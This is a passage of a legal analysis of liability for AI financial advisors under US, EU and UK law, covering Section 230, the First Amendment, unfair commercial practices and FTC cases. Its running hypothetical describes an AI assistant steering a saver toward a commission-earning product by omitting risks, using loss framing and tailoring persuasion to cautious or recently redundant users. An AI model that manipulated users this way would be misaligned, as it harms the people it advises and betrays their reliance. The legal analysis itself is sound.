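Disclaimers can still matter in private lawsuits, where the claimant often has to show reasonable reliance. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to produce them, so *Moffatt* does not settle whether a well-drafted term might have protected the airline. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case, a Georgia court ruled for the company partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about inaccuracy and the journalist who received the false statement had not believed it, though most savers lack a journalist's means of checking.

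A general warning is also poorly suited to correcting slant. A saver who reads "AI can make mistakes" will expect occasional errors, which might favour any of the three products, but won't learn from it that every answer leans towards B. A notice that the operator earns commission on B is more useful because the saver can then see which way to correct. However, such notices had mixed results in the experiments on disclosure, and the claim "B will almost certainly beat cash" would still be untrue if the commission were disclosed.

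### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for other people's content. A service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

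Those who favor protecting chatbots argue that a model recombines text written by others in response to a user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from web pages. Opponents argue that a chatbot composes new sentences, and that being responsible for content even "in part" is enough to lose protection. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text is not protected because it goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. His remarks are not binding, and the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on the point.

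Courts often ask whether the service contributed to what makes the content unlawful. On that test, the answer could differ for each of the saver's three problems:

- If the assistant turns an 80% chance into "almost certainly", the misleading part is its own, and Section 230 is unlikely to help.
- If it quotes the fund manager's brochure word for word, the company has a much better case.
- If it lists C beside B using accurate descriptions from the funds' websites, the company can argue that choosing and ordering other people's material is what publishers do. Many courts have accepted this for search results and social media feeds, but in 2024 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own speech.

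A bank that uses another firm's model might also argue that the model's developer is the "other" content provider. That argument seems weak if the bank supplied the product list and the instruction to promote B, because the bank would then have helped develop the answer. In *FTC v. LeadClick* (2016), a federal appeals court refused Section 230 protection to an advertising network that had helped develop its affiliates' deceptive pages.

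Recent litigation has made Section 230 a less valuable defence but hasn't settled whether it covers generated text. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit over false statements by Google's chatbot Bard. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge applied ordinary defamation precedents at this early stage and left the new questions about AI for later. In August the Ninth Circuit ruled, in litigation against social media companies, that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt objects that this removes the law's main benefit, which was that weak cases could be dismissed before they became expensive. An AI company that would win under Section 230 may now have to spend more to do so.

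### Does the First Amendment protect an AI's advice?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to regulate speech. An AI company that relies on it has to show that a model's output counts as speech, and then that the law in question restricts that speech too much.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the leading case on whether AI output is speech, ended without deciding the question. A mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence and, as Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* notes, deceptive and unfair trade practices. The company compared the chatbot to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne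 Conway refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to Middle Tennessee State University's website on the First Amendment. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, and she let claims proceed against Google over its alleged role in developing the technology. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

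The dispute is about whether speech needs a human speaker with something to express. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. The free-speech group FIRE replied that courts have consistently applied the First Amendment to new media, and that the ruling departed from that practice. Companies can also avoid the question of intent by invoking users' right to receive information.

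An instruction to promote B would supply the missing human intent, but it would also make the output look like commercial speech, which has less protection. Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court decision, the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a bank could not use it to defend "B will almost certainly beat cash". "An 80% chance of a gain" is true, so a law banning the phrase would have to directly advance a substantial government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A law requiring the bank to add "and a 1 in 5 chance of losing 1,000" would be much easier to defend, because courts are more lenient towards rules that make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts.

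Advice from an assistant with no stake is probably not commercial speech, so the government would have less room to regulate it. The government might try to treat the assistant like a licensed adviser and regulate its advice as professional conduct. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* makes that harder. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. On 31 March 2026 the court ruled 8–1 that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint and required strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. It sent the case back to the lower courts to apply that test.

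The US Supreme Court refused to recognise "professional speech" as a category with weaker protection, but it left several kinds of regulation in place. Laws against fraud and requirements to disclose uncontroversial facts in commercial speech generally escape strict scrutiny. Informed-consent rules usually do too, because they accompany a physical procedure that would be an assault without consent. The court also distinguished malpractice claims, which require proof that a breach of duty caused an injury. A saver's claim over a loss caused by careless advice is therefore more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than a state's fine on an advisor merely for recommending a particular option.

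The reach of *Chiles* is disputed. Chemerinsky (2026), in *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, warns that, if followed, it could endanger countless regulations of what professionals tell their clients. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) also expects it to affect laws well beyond conversion therapy. But the majority called the question "a narrow one", and a federal district court in Colorado distinguished the decision on the day it came out, in *Defending Education v. Sullivan*. Bloomberg's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* notes that the majority professed to limit its ruling to laws banning treatments that consist only of speech. That limit does little to protect rules on AI advisors, because an assistant that compares A, B and C for the saver produces only words.

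## When is slanted framing unfair under EU and UK consumer law?

An AI advisor's framing is unfair under EU and UK consumer law if it misleads customers, puts undue pressure on them or falls below the care they can expect from an honest trader, and is also likely to change what an average consumer decides. Mentioning B's likely gain but leaving out its possible loss is usually unfair. If the assistant gives all the figures but chooses the wording that sells B, it is much harder to show that its operator has broken the law, although a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) leaves that possible.

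### The tests in the UCPD

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) starts with a general ban in Article 5. A practice is unfair under this general clause if it meets two conditions:

- It is contrary to professional diligence, which is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in line with honest market practice or good faith.
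- It materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. This means that it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made.

The average consumer is a notional person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

Articles 6 to 9 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive cover misleading and aggressive practices, and they do not require separate proof that the trader was careless. The CJEU held in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) that a practice that is misleading under Article 6 is unfair even if the trader met the standard of professional diligence.

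Article 6 bans misleading actions. A trader can breach it by giving false information, or by deceiving the average consumer through "overall presentation" even when every statement is correct. The deception must concern a listed matter, such as the product's benefits, its risks, the results to expect from it or the trader's motives. The false information or presentation must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise make. In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), the CJEU accepted that a trader can mislead people about a price by highlighting one part of it and making another much less visible.

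Article 7 bans misleading omissions of material information, which is the information the average consumer needs in the context to make an informed decision. A trader may not leave this information out, hide it, or give it unclearly or too late, if doing so is likely to change the consumer's decision. The same applies to concealing a commercial purpose that is not already apparent. Courts must allow for the medium's limits of space and time, but this will rarely help a chatbot's operator, because a chatbot has room to include the missing information.

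Articles 8 and 9 ban aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change their decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, so that the consumer is much less able to make an informed decision. Relevant factors include the timing and persistence of the practice, abusive language, and whether the trader knowingly exploits a serious misfortune.

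None of these tests requires an intention to mislead. Under Article 11, courts and authorities must be able to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. The UCPD therefore covers a slant that a model picked up in training.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive permits ordinary persuasion. Its preamble allows marketing that influences people "without impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", and Article 5 allows exaggeration that traders do not mean literally.

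### A loan, an insurance policy and seven days

The CJEU dealt with framing directly in *Compass Banca SpA v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024). From January 2015 to July 2018, the Italian bank Compass Banca offered personal loans together with insurance against risks not necessarily connected with the loans. Customers could take the loan without the insurance, but the bank presented both contracts at the same time.

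Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, opened an investigation in September 2018. It considered that the presentation limited borrowers' freedom of choice and that the bank had not told them the insurance was optional. It asked the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused, arguing that the gap was disproportionate and that not all its competitors would have to observe one. It offered instead to let every customer cancel the insurance without affecting the loan. It later also offered to contact customers seven days after they signed, ask whether they wanted to keep the policy, and pay that week's premium.

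Under the AGCM's plan, borrowers would have decided about insurance once the loan was settled, whereas under the bank's plan they would have reconsidered a policy they had already signed. The AGCM rejected the bank's offer, and in November 2019 it ruled the practice aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million. The bank lost in a regional court and appealed to the Council of State, which referred five questions to the CJEU.

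The Council of State first asked whether the average consumer is a perfectly rational "homo economicus" or a person of bounded rationality, who decides on limited information and may be swayed by how an offer is framed. The CJEU kept the existing definition but held that it leaves room for cognitive biases. A "reasonably well-informed" consumer knows what any consumer can be presumed to know, and relies on the trader for the details of the particular deal. A "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer can still be biased. But a risk of bias is not enough to prove material distortion; it must be established that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would affect a reasonably careful person strongly enough to change their behaviour materially.

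The second question was whether framing information so that an optional product looks compulsory is aggressive in itself. The CJEU answered that only the practices listed in Annex I to the UCPD are unfair in all circumstances, and that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not on the list. Such an offer is also not undue influence by itself, because undue influence requires pressure. This is true even if the offer is likely to create a framing bias and gives consumers no time between signing the two contracts. The offer could still be misleading if it made consumers think they needed the insurance to get the loan, and a trader who presents two separate offers together may have to give extra information to prevent this. The bank maintained that it had given this information. The CJEU left it to the Council of State to decide whether the practice was misleading, aggressive or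 neither.

The third and fourth questions were about the seven-day gap. The CJEU held that an authority cannot impose a general waiting period in advance unless national legislation provides for one. Once an authority has found a particular trader's practice unfair, it can order that trader to leave a reasonable gap if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. EU insurance law does not prevent such an order. The fifth question, on the burden of proof, assumed that the practice was automatically aggressive, so the CJEU did not need to answer it.

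### How much the judgment changed

One view is that *Compass Banca* changed nothing, because EU law never assumed that consumers were perfectly rational. Advocate General Emiliou, who advised the CJEU on the case, pointed out that consumers who always acted rationally would not need protection from distortion. The CJEU had already ruled in *Teekanne* that pictures on a food package can mislead people even if the list of ingredients is correct.

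Some commentators instead celebrate the judgment as a victory for behavioural economics. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a post on a European consumer law blog, sets out both views and adopts neither. It notes that the CJEU seems to have set a high bar for using behavioural evidence, and that biases are only one influence on a borrower's choice, alongside an urgent need for money and the complexity of the contracts.

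Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) take a middle position in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, calling the judgment a cautious update. Earlier rulings had made allowances for inattentive or confused consumers in particular fields, such as trade marks and food. *Compass Banca* was the first to recognise in general terms that biases can distort the average consumer's behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert conclude that national courts must now take these biases into account, but expect courts in different countries to disagree about when someone has "duly established" a distortion. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, partly criticises the judgment but agrees that it allows courts to change how they construct the average consumer. Jakubek describes the CJEU's recent consumer rulings as consequential but ambiguous.

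The middle position seems right, and the change concerns evidence more than the standard itself. A bank can no longer argue that research on framing is irrelevant because a circumspect person would see through the wording. But anyone relying on that research still has to show that it applies to the bank's own customers and products.

### What the UK kept and changed

The UK's rules are now in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which replaced regulations from 2008 and applies to practices from 6 April 2025. In its guidance *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), the CMA tells traders they can generally expect the same or similar requirements as before. The UCPD's tests for misleading actions, misleading omissions, aggressive practices and professional diligence remain. The Act also states expressly that true information is misleading if a trader presents it in a misleading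 way. The CJEU decided *Compass Banca* after EU law had stopped applying in the UK, so UK courts do not have to follow it, but they may take it into account.

Some differences between the DMCC Act and the UCPD make slanted framing easier to challenge in the UK:

- *What the deception is about.* Under the UCPD it must concern something on the list in Article 6. Under the DMCC Act it can concern any matter relevant to a transactional decision.
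- *How strong the effect must be.* For breaches of professional diligence and aggressive practices, the UCPD requires an appreciable or significant impairment as well as a changed decision. The DMCC Act requires only that the practice is likely to change the decision, although its definition of undue influence still includes a significant limit on the consumer's ability to make an informed one.
- *Missing information.* If a trader describes a product and its price in a way that lets the consumer decide whether to buy, the DMCC Act calls this an invitation to purchase. Leaving out the product's main characteristics is then unfair whether or not it affects anyone's decision.
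- *Hidden information.* The DMCC Act treats the average consumer as not knowing anything that the trader concealed, even if the consumer might have known it from another source.

In *The other DMCC consumer law changes no-one is talking about*, the law firm CMS objects that the rule on hidden information now lets regulators ignore the fact that something would be obvious to every real consumer. In the saver's case, this could prevent a bank whose assistant buried B's possible loss from defending itself by arguing that everyone knows investments can fall. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, suggests that the rule might also cover how a trader presents or obscures information online.

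Most criminal offences in the DMCC Act do not require intent either. A trader charged with misleading customers has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and the breach was due to a mistake, another person's act or something else beyond its control. The offence of breaching professional diligence does require knowledge or recklessness, but a trader who never considered whether its practice met that standard counts as reckless under the Act. A bank therefore does not protect itself by avoiding tests that might reveal a slant in its assistant.

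### Gains and losses in the saver's case

The saver counts as a consumer in both the UK and the EU. The CMA notes that a person who invests spare money can be a consumer if investing is not part of their main business. The table shows how the tests apply to five ways of presenting B.

| What the assistant writes | Most relevant test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "An 80% chance of a gain", with nothing about a loss | Misleading omission | Unfair, unless the loss is clear from the rest of the conversation |
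| "A 1 in 5 chance of losing 1,000", with nothing about a gain | Misleading omission | Unfair if it would put an average saver off B |
| A warm paragraph about the gain, with the loss in a short clause at the end | Misleading overall presentation | Depends on how easily an average saver would overlook the loss |
| All the figures, then "choosing A means giving up a likely 600" | General clause | Probably lawful, unless someone proves that it distorts decisions |
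| The same sentence again and again after the saver has chosen A | Aggressive practice | Unfair if the persistence amounts to pressure |

Someone saving for a house deposit needs to know that they will lose 1,000 if B does not produce its gain. Under the UCPD, an enforcer would also have to show that the missing fact was likely to change an average saver's decision, which seems plausible because A is a close rival. This step may be unnecessary in the UK. If the assistant gave B's price as well as its features, the answer was probably an invitation to purchase, and the possible loss is surely one of B's main characteristics.

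The sentence that mentions only the loss could be unfair for the same reason, because deciding not to buy is also a transactional decision. An assistant is not allowed to frighten savers away from B by hiding its likely gain, even if A is safer.

The hardest case is when the assistant gives all the figures and then adds, "choosing A means giving up a likely 600". Deceiving people normally means giving them a false belief, and this saver has none. The sentence only changes the reference point, so that A's guaranteed 4% looks like a loss. Article 6 is hard to apply because the saver is not mistaken about B's benefits or risks. The wider wording of the DMCC Act makes little difference, since it still requires information or a presentation that misleads.

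The remaining route is the general clause. An enforcer would have to show that the bank fell short of honest practice, for instance by testing several wordings and keeping the one that sold the most of the product on which it earns commission. The enforcer would also have to show a material distortion. *Compass Banca* allows evidence of bias on this point, but the epidemic experiment would be weak evidence because it asked a hypothetical question about disease. The bank's own test results would be much stronger. In the UK, the CMA's guidance does not require evidence that a practice affected actual consumers, but a court would still need some reason to believe that the sentence was likely to change an average saver's decision.

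Even good test results may not settle whether a practice distorts the average consumer's decision. The persuading chatbot in the e-book trial shifted about a third of choices, but the other two-thirds of readers might have made the same kind of choice without the persuasion. If so, and if the average consumer is simply the typical customer, the chatbot did not change the average consumer's decision. Under the preamble to the UCPD, the test is not statistical and courts must judge the typical reaction, so no fixed percentage proves a distortion. A court could reasonably decide that a practice that changes a third of decisions is likely to change the average consumer's. It is much less clear how a court would treat a bank whose wording changes one decision in ten.

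An undisclosed commission would strengthen any of these cases. Customers may assume that a bank's own assistant is there to sell the bank's products, but they have less reason to suspect that a general assistant is selling anything. An operator that hides its commission on B may therefore be failing to reveal its commercial purpose, which is a misleading omission in itself if it is likely to change the customer's decision.

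### A different text for every saver

Asking how an average person would react makes sense for a poster, which is the same for everyone who passes it, but an AI advisor can write a different sentence for each saver, based on what that saver has told it.

The simplified model from the first section shows why this matters. Suppose the average consumer counts losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains and measures both from the 10,400 that A guarantees. A is then worth 0 to them, and B is worth 0.8 × 600 − 1.5 × 0.2 × 1,400 = 60. They already prefer B, so adding that A means "giving up a likely 600" does not change their choice.

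A more cautious saver counts losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains. B is then worth 0.8 × 600 − 2.5 × 0.2 × 1,400 = −220, so the saver prefers A. If the sentence moves the reference point to 11,000, A is worth −1,500 and B −1,000, and the saver switches to B. An assistant that used the sentence only on people who seemed afraid of losses could change the decision of almost everyone who read it, but a court that considered only the average consumer would find no effect.

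Under both laws, if a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the court has to consider an average member of that group. The average member of a group of cautious savers would switch to B, so the effect would count. The CMA's guidance lists a message's language and context among the signs of targeting. A bank that told its assistant to use the sentence on nervous customers has clearly directed it at them. The position is less clear if the model adapted to each customer without instructions and nobody defined a group.

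The group an assistant addresses shrinks as it learns more about the customer. It might address savers over 60, then those who fear losses, then those who have also recently lost a partner. Eventually the group has one member, and the "average" consumer is the actual customer. The CJEU ruled out such an individual test in *Compass Banca*. It held that the test is objective, does not depend on what the particular person knows, and does not correspond to people who are less or more careful than average. This approach has a good justification, because a trader who publishes an advertisement cannot foresee every unusual reaction. But the justification is weaker for a trader whose system predicts how each reader will react and writes accordingly.

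A court could avoid the problem by treating the whole system as the commercial practice. The UCPD's definition includes a "course of conduct", and a policy of giving each customer the wording most likely to persuade them applies equally to everyone. The court would then ask whether an average consumer who used such an assistant would be likely to decide differently. In the UK, the CMA treats every single act as a practice, but running such a system is also an act. This reading of both texts is reasonable but not established.

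Hinrichs and De Hert describe critics of the average consumer standard who want to go further and treat everyone as vulnerable, because digital services can detect, amplify or even create people's weaknesses. The CJEU did not take up this idea in *Compass Banca*. *Who is the average consumer?* offers a reason to keep the standard, arguing that a judge who applies it is deciding how much protection consumers should have rather than describing real people. On that approach, a judge assessing a personalised answer would decide how much suspicion the law should expect from someone reading what looks like advice written for them. The CJEU already accepts that attention varies with the type of product, and that the average consumer may lack the technical knowledge to understand every part of an offer. It would be a small step to accept that people are also less guarded in a helpful conversation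 than when looking at a poster.

### Who counts as vulnerable

The EU and UK texts differ more in their rules protecting vulnerable consumers. Article 5(3) of the UCPD applies if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this. The court then assesses the practice from the perspective of an average member of that group. The article lists only infirmity, age and credulity, but the European Commission's 2021 guidance interprets the list as open and includes vulnerability that depends on the situation.

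The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* adds "the circumstances they are in" and makes clear that the list is not exhaustive. It also drops the requirements that the group be clearly identifiable and that the practice affect nobody else. The CMA's guidance gives mourning, divorce and job loss as examples of such circumstances. Advertisers of training courses for people who have just been made redundant should expect the CMA to judge their claims from the position of someone who has lost a job.

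Suppose the saver writes, "I was made redundant last month and this is all I have." The bank could hardly argue that it could not foresee the vulnerability, because the customer described it to the bank's own assistant. The CMA regards foreseeability as an objective test, so it would not matter that no employee had read the message. A UK court would ask how the average recently redundant saver would react to "giving up a likely 600", but an EU court would first have to decide whether redundancy counts as a vulnerability under Article 5(3).

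The rules on aggressive practices differ in a similar way. Under Article 9 of the UCPD, exploiting a consumer's misfortune counts against a trader who is aware of the misfortune. If only the model has processed the saver's message, the bank can argue that it was not aware of the redundancy, although this is hard to reconcile with the principle that a business answers for its chatbot as it would for an employee. The equivalent factor in the DMCC Act is whether the practice "exploits any vulnerability of a consumer", and it does not mention awareness. Under both laws, the enforcer has to show pressure. An assistant that answered "At 4% your savings won't last, so you can't afford to play safe" would come much closer to applying pressure than one that set out A and B in a table.

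Of these characteristics, credulity might apply most widely to AI advice. The CMA uses the word neutrally, for people who are more inclined to believe certain claims for whatever reason. If only some savers trust AI advisors as much as participants in the lottery experiment did, those savers could be a vulnerable group. If most savers do, the average consumer shares that trust, and a court should take it into account in every case.

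## When is slanted framing deceptive, unfair or abusive under US consumer law?

Slanted framing is deceptive under US law if it is likely to give reasonable customers a false belief about something that matters to their choice. An assistant that mentions B's likely gain but omits its possible loss probably breaks that rule. If the saver has all the figures and the assistant only chooses wording that helps sell B, the bans on deception and unfairness give the saver little protection. The ban on abusive practices fits better because it covers taking advantage of a customer's trust, but it applies only to consumer finance and excludes most investment firms. The leading case on manipulative interfaces did not resolve how far wording alone can break these rules, because Amazon settled for $2.5 billion two days after the trial opened.

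### Deception

Section 5 bans deceptive practices without defining them. The FTC (1983) supplied a definition in a policy statement, over the dissent of two commissioners, and courts apply much the same test today. It has three elements:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
- It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
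- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer decides or does.

As under the UCPD, an enforcer does not have to prove intent.

The FTC looks at the overall impression, or "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Leaving out a helpful fact is not deceptive unless the claim misleads without it. "An 80% chance of a gain" probably does mislead, because a saver used to bank deposits could reasonably assume that the worst outcome is no gain. The possible loss is also material, since it is one of B's central characteristics. "A 1 in 5 chance of losing 1,000" is less clearly misleading on its own, because most people would guess that a risky product has some upside, though they might badly underestimate it.

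The FTC warns that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. It is therefore legally risky for an assistant to open with B's 80% and mention the loss six messages later.

When the assistant gives all the figures and then adds "choosing A means giving up a likely 600", the saver has no false belief about B but may have one about the advice. The FTC generally leaves opinions alone if consumers understand their source and limits, but it can act against an opinion the speaker does not honestly hold. A saver who takes the sentence as a disinterested assessment is mistaken if the operator earns commission on B. The FTC (2016) applied its deception test to advertising that looks like something else, and its settlement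 with the loan-comparison site LendEDU rested on a similar idea. The hidden commission is a stronger ground for challenging the sentence than its wording.

US law also covers practices that affect only some customers more easily than the EU and UK average consumer test does. Under the 1983 statement, a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false, and misleading a significant minority is enough. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC finding against the tyre maker Firestone on evidence that an advertisement had misled 10 to 15% of buyers. However, those buyers came away with a false belief. The e-book trial measured how many people changed their choice, and many of them may not have believed anything false.

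### Unfairness

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test does not require a false belief, so it might seem to suit wording that is accurate but slanted.

An injury is hard to find in the saver's case. Suppose an assistant's wording moves 1,000 savers from A to B. In four years out of five, they end up with 600,000 more in total than A would have paid, and in the fifth they end up with 1.4 million less. On average they gain 0.8 × 600,000 − 0.2 × 1,400,000 = 200,000, and the operator can claim this as a benefit that outweighs the harm. The FTC could answer that the average doesn't show the harm to savers who needed the whole sum for a house deposit. That answer is good if the operator knew who those savers were, but weaker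 if the assistant gave everybody the same sentence.

The operator can also argue that a saver with all the figures could have avoided the loss by choosing A. The FTC might reply that people cannot guard against steering they do not notice, and few e-book readers noticed it. But even a saver who missed the slant had a table of the possible results, and a court may be reluctant to call an injury unavoidable when the saver had the information to choose well.

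### Abusiveness

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans abusive practices in consumer finance, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the ban. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
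- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests when choosing or using it
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests

A claim of abusive conduct does not require a false statement or proof of substantial injury. The most promising ground against an AI advisor is the consumer's reliance on it, since an assistant that asks about a saver's plans and then recommends a product may well seem to be acting for the saver. Whether that reliance is reasonable would depend on how the operator describes the assistant. A bank that calls its assistant "your personal guide" would find it harder to argue that customers should have treated it as a salesperson.

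In a 2024 circular, the CFPB similarly said that comparison website operators who steer consumers towards financial products for the operators' own gain can breach the ban by abusing consumers' reasonable reliance. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, including its 2023 policy statement on abusiveness. The statute has not changed, but companies can no longer rely on that guidance as the agency's current position.

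| What the assistant writes | Deceptive? | Unfair? | Abusive, where that ban applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An 80% chance of a gain", with nothing about a loss | Probably | Possibly, for savers who could not afford the loss | Probably, if it exploits their ignorance of the risk |
| "A 1 in 5 chance of losing 1,000", with nothing about a gain | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly, if the operator profits when savers avoid B |
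| All the figures, then "choosing A means giving up a likely 600" | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly, if savers reasonably rely on the assistant to act for them |
| The same sentence, with a hidden commission on B | Probably, about the advice | Probably not | Probably, on the same condition |

The last column may not help this saver, because B is probably a security and the Dodd-Frank Act largely excludes firms that securities regulators already supervise. The ban would matter more for loans. It would cover an assistant that steered a borrower towards a more expensive loan to earn commission, and the extra interest would also be a clear injury under the unfairness test.

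### Two buttons at Amazon's checkout

In *FTC v. Amazon*, the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) alleged that Amazon had used dark patterns to enrol millions of people without their consent in Prime, its paid subscription for fast delivery and video.

Amazon customers without Prime reached a page they could not skip on the way to the checkout. In one version, an orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery". Clicking it started a Prime trial at once, even if the customer never finished the purchase. To decline, the customer had to click a less prominent blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, FREE delivery". Amazon put the price and the automatic renewal terms in small print below. Cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages, in a process Amazon called "Iliad".

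The blue link is a loss frame because it describes declining a subscription as giving up free delivery, much as "giving up a likely 600" describes choosing A. Some customers would have had free delivery anyway, because their orders already qualified for it.

According to the FTC, Amazon staff made the page clearer in 2020 by replacing the link with a "No thanks" button, making the price easier to see, and putting "Prime" or "Free Trial" on the enrolment button. The FTC says subscriptions fell and two executives reversed the changes. This is good evidence that the old page as a whole increased subscriptions, but it does not show how many came from the loss frame, because Amazon changed the layout, price display and labels together.

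The FTC sued under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which covers online sales where the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges. ROSCA requires these sellers to disclose all material terms clearly before they take billing details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

Amazon asked the US District Court for the Western District of Washington to dismiss the case, arguing that the price and renewal terms were in bold on the same page as the button. The court refused in its *Order* (2024). At that stage, Judge John Chun had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true. He held that a reasonable customer could think that both options were only about delivery speed, or that the orange button was the only way forward. He also considered context, since someone accepting a free trial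 as a gift is less likely to study small print than someone opening a long-term account. A court could reason similarly about a friendly conversation with an AI advisor.

By September 2025 each side had evidence and had asked for a ruling without a trial. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington settled some questions and left others to a jury.

| Question | Ruling on 17 September 2025 |
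|---|---|
| Does ROSCA apply to Prime? | Yes |
| Did Amazon take billing details before disclosing Prime's terms? | Yes, in breach of ROSCA |
| Did Amazon disclose the terms clearly? | For the jury |
| Did customers give express informed consent? | For the jury |
| Was cancelling simple? | For the jury |

The Section 5 claim depended on whether customers had consented, so it went to the jury too. The FTC had survey evidence that people had enrolled without informed consent, and an internal document that called unintended enrolment "an unspoken cancer". Amazon had expert evidence that shoppers understand what a coloured button beside a "No thanks" link means. Chun held that a reasonable jury could find for either side. He rejected Amazon's arguments that ROSCA was too vague to enforce and that it restricted free speech, and held two executives personally liable for any violations the FTC could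 prove against the company.

Amazon and the FTC settled on 25 September 2025, two days after opening arguments began, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people had signed up unintentionally or struggled to cancel.

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) also requires Amazon to give customers a clear way to decline Prime, and expressly prohibits the wording "no thanks, I don't want free shipping". The enrolment button must mention Prime, and the sign-up page must always show the price and state that the subscription renews automatically.

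The order therefore bans a particular loss frame, but only because Amazon agreed to the order. It covers Prime subscriptions in the US and does not bind other companies. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, except where the order states otherwise, and told Fortune (2025) that it and its executives had "always followed the law". No jury decided whether the blue link misled anyone. Other companies can treat the order as a guide to what the FTC will challenge, but can still argue in court that the same words are lawful.

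ROSCA would apply to an assistant that sold its own subscription with automatic renewal, but not to a one-off purchase of B. The FTC tried to set more detailed rules for such subscriptions in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in July 2025.

### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay advertised its AI service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and claimed it could substitute for a human lawyer's expertise. The FTC alleged that the service could not do this. The commissioners approved a final order 5–0 on 16 January 2025. It requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and it bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

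If the saver's bank advertised its assistant as being "as good as a financial planner", the bank would face the same problem. The order is much less useful against "choosing A means giving up a likely 600", because the FTC challenged DoNotPay's promises about its service and did not ask whether particular answers had steered anyone. Its reasoning would not cover an assistant with modest advertising and slanted answers.

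In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. That suggests some reluctance to hold developers responsible for text their customers might misuse, but a bank whose own assistant misleads its customers is a different case.

### State consumer and chatbot laws

Every state has a law against deceptive trade practices, and many also ban unfair ones. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but most state laws let them sue. The law firm Olshan's *Alleged "dark patterns" now in play in at least four separate actions* describes one such suit, in which a customer challenged Amazon under Washington's consumer protection act. In California, as Chun noted in his 2024 ruling, claimants must show that a significant portion of the public or of targeted consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. They do not have to show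 that most people would be, and the same is true under federal law.

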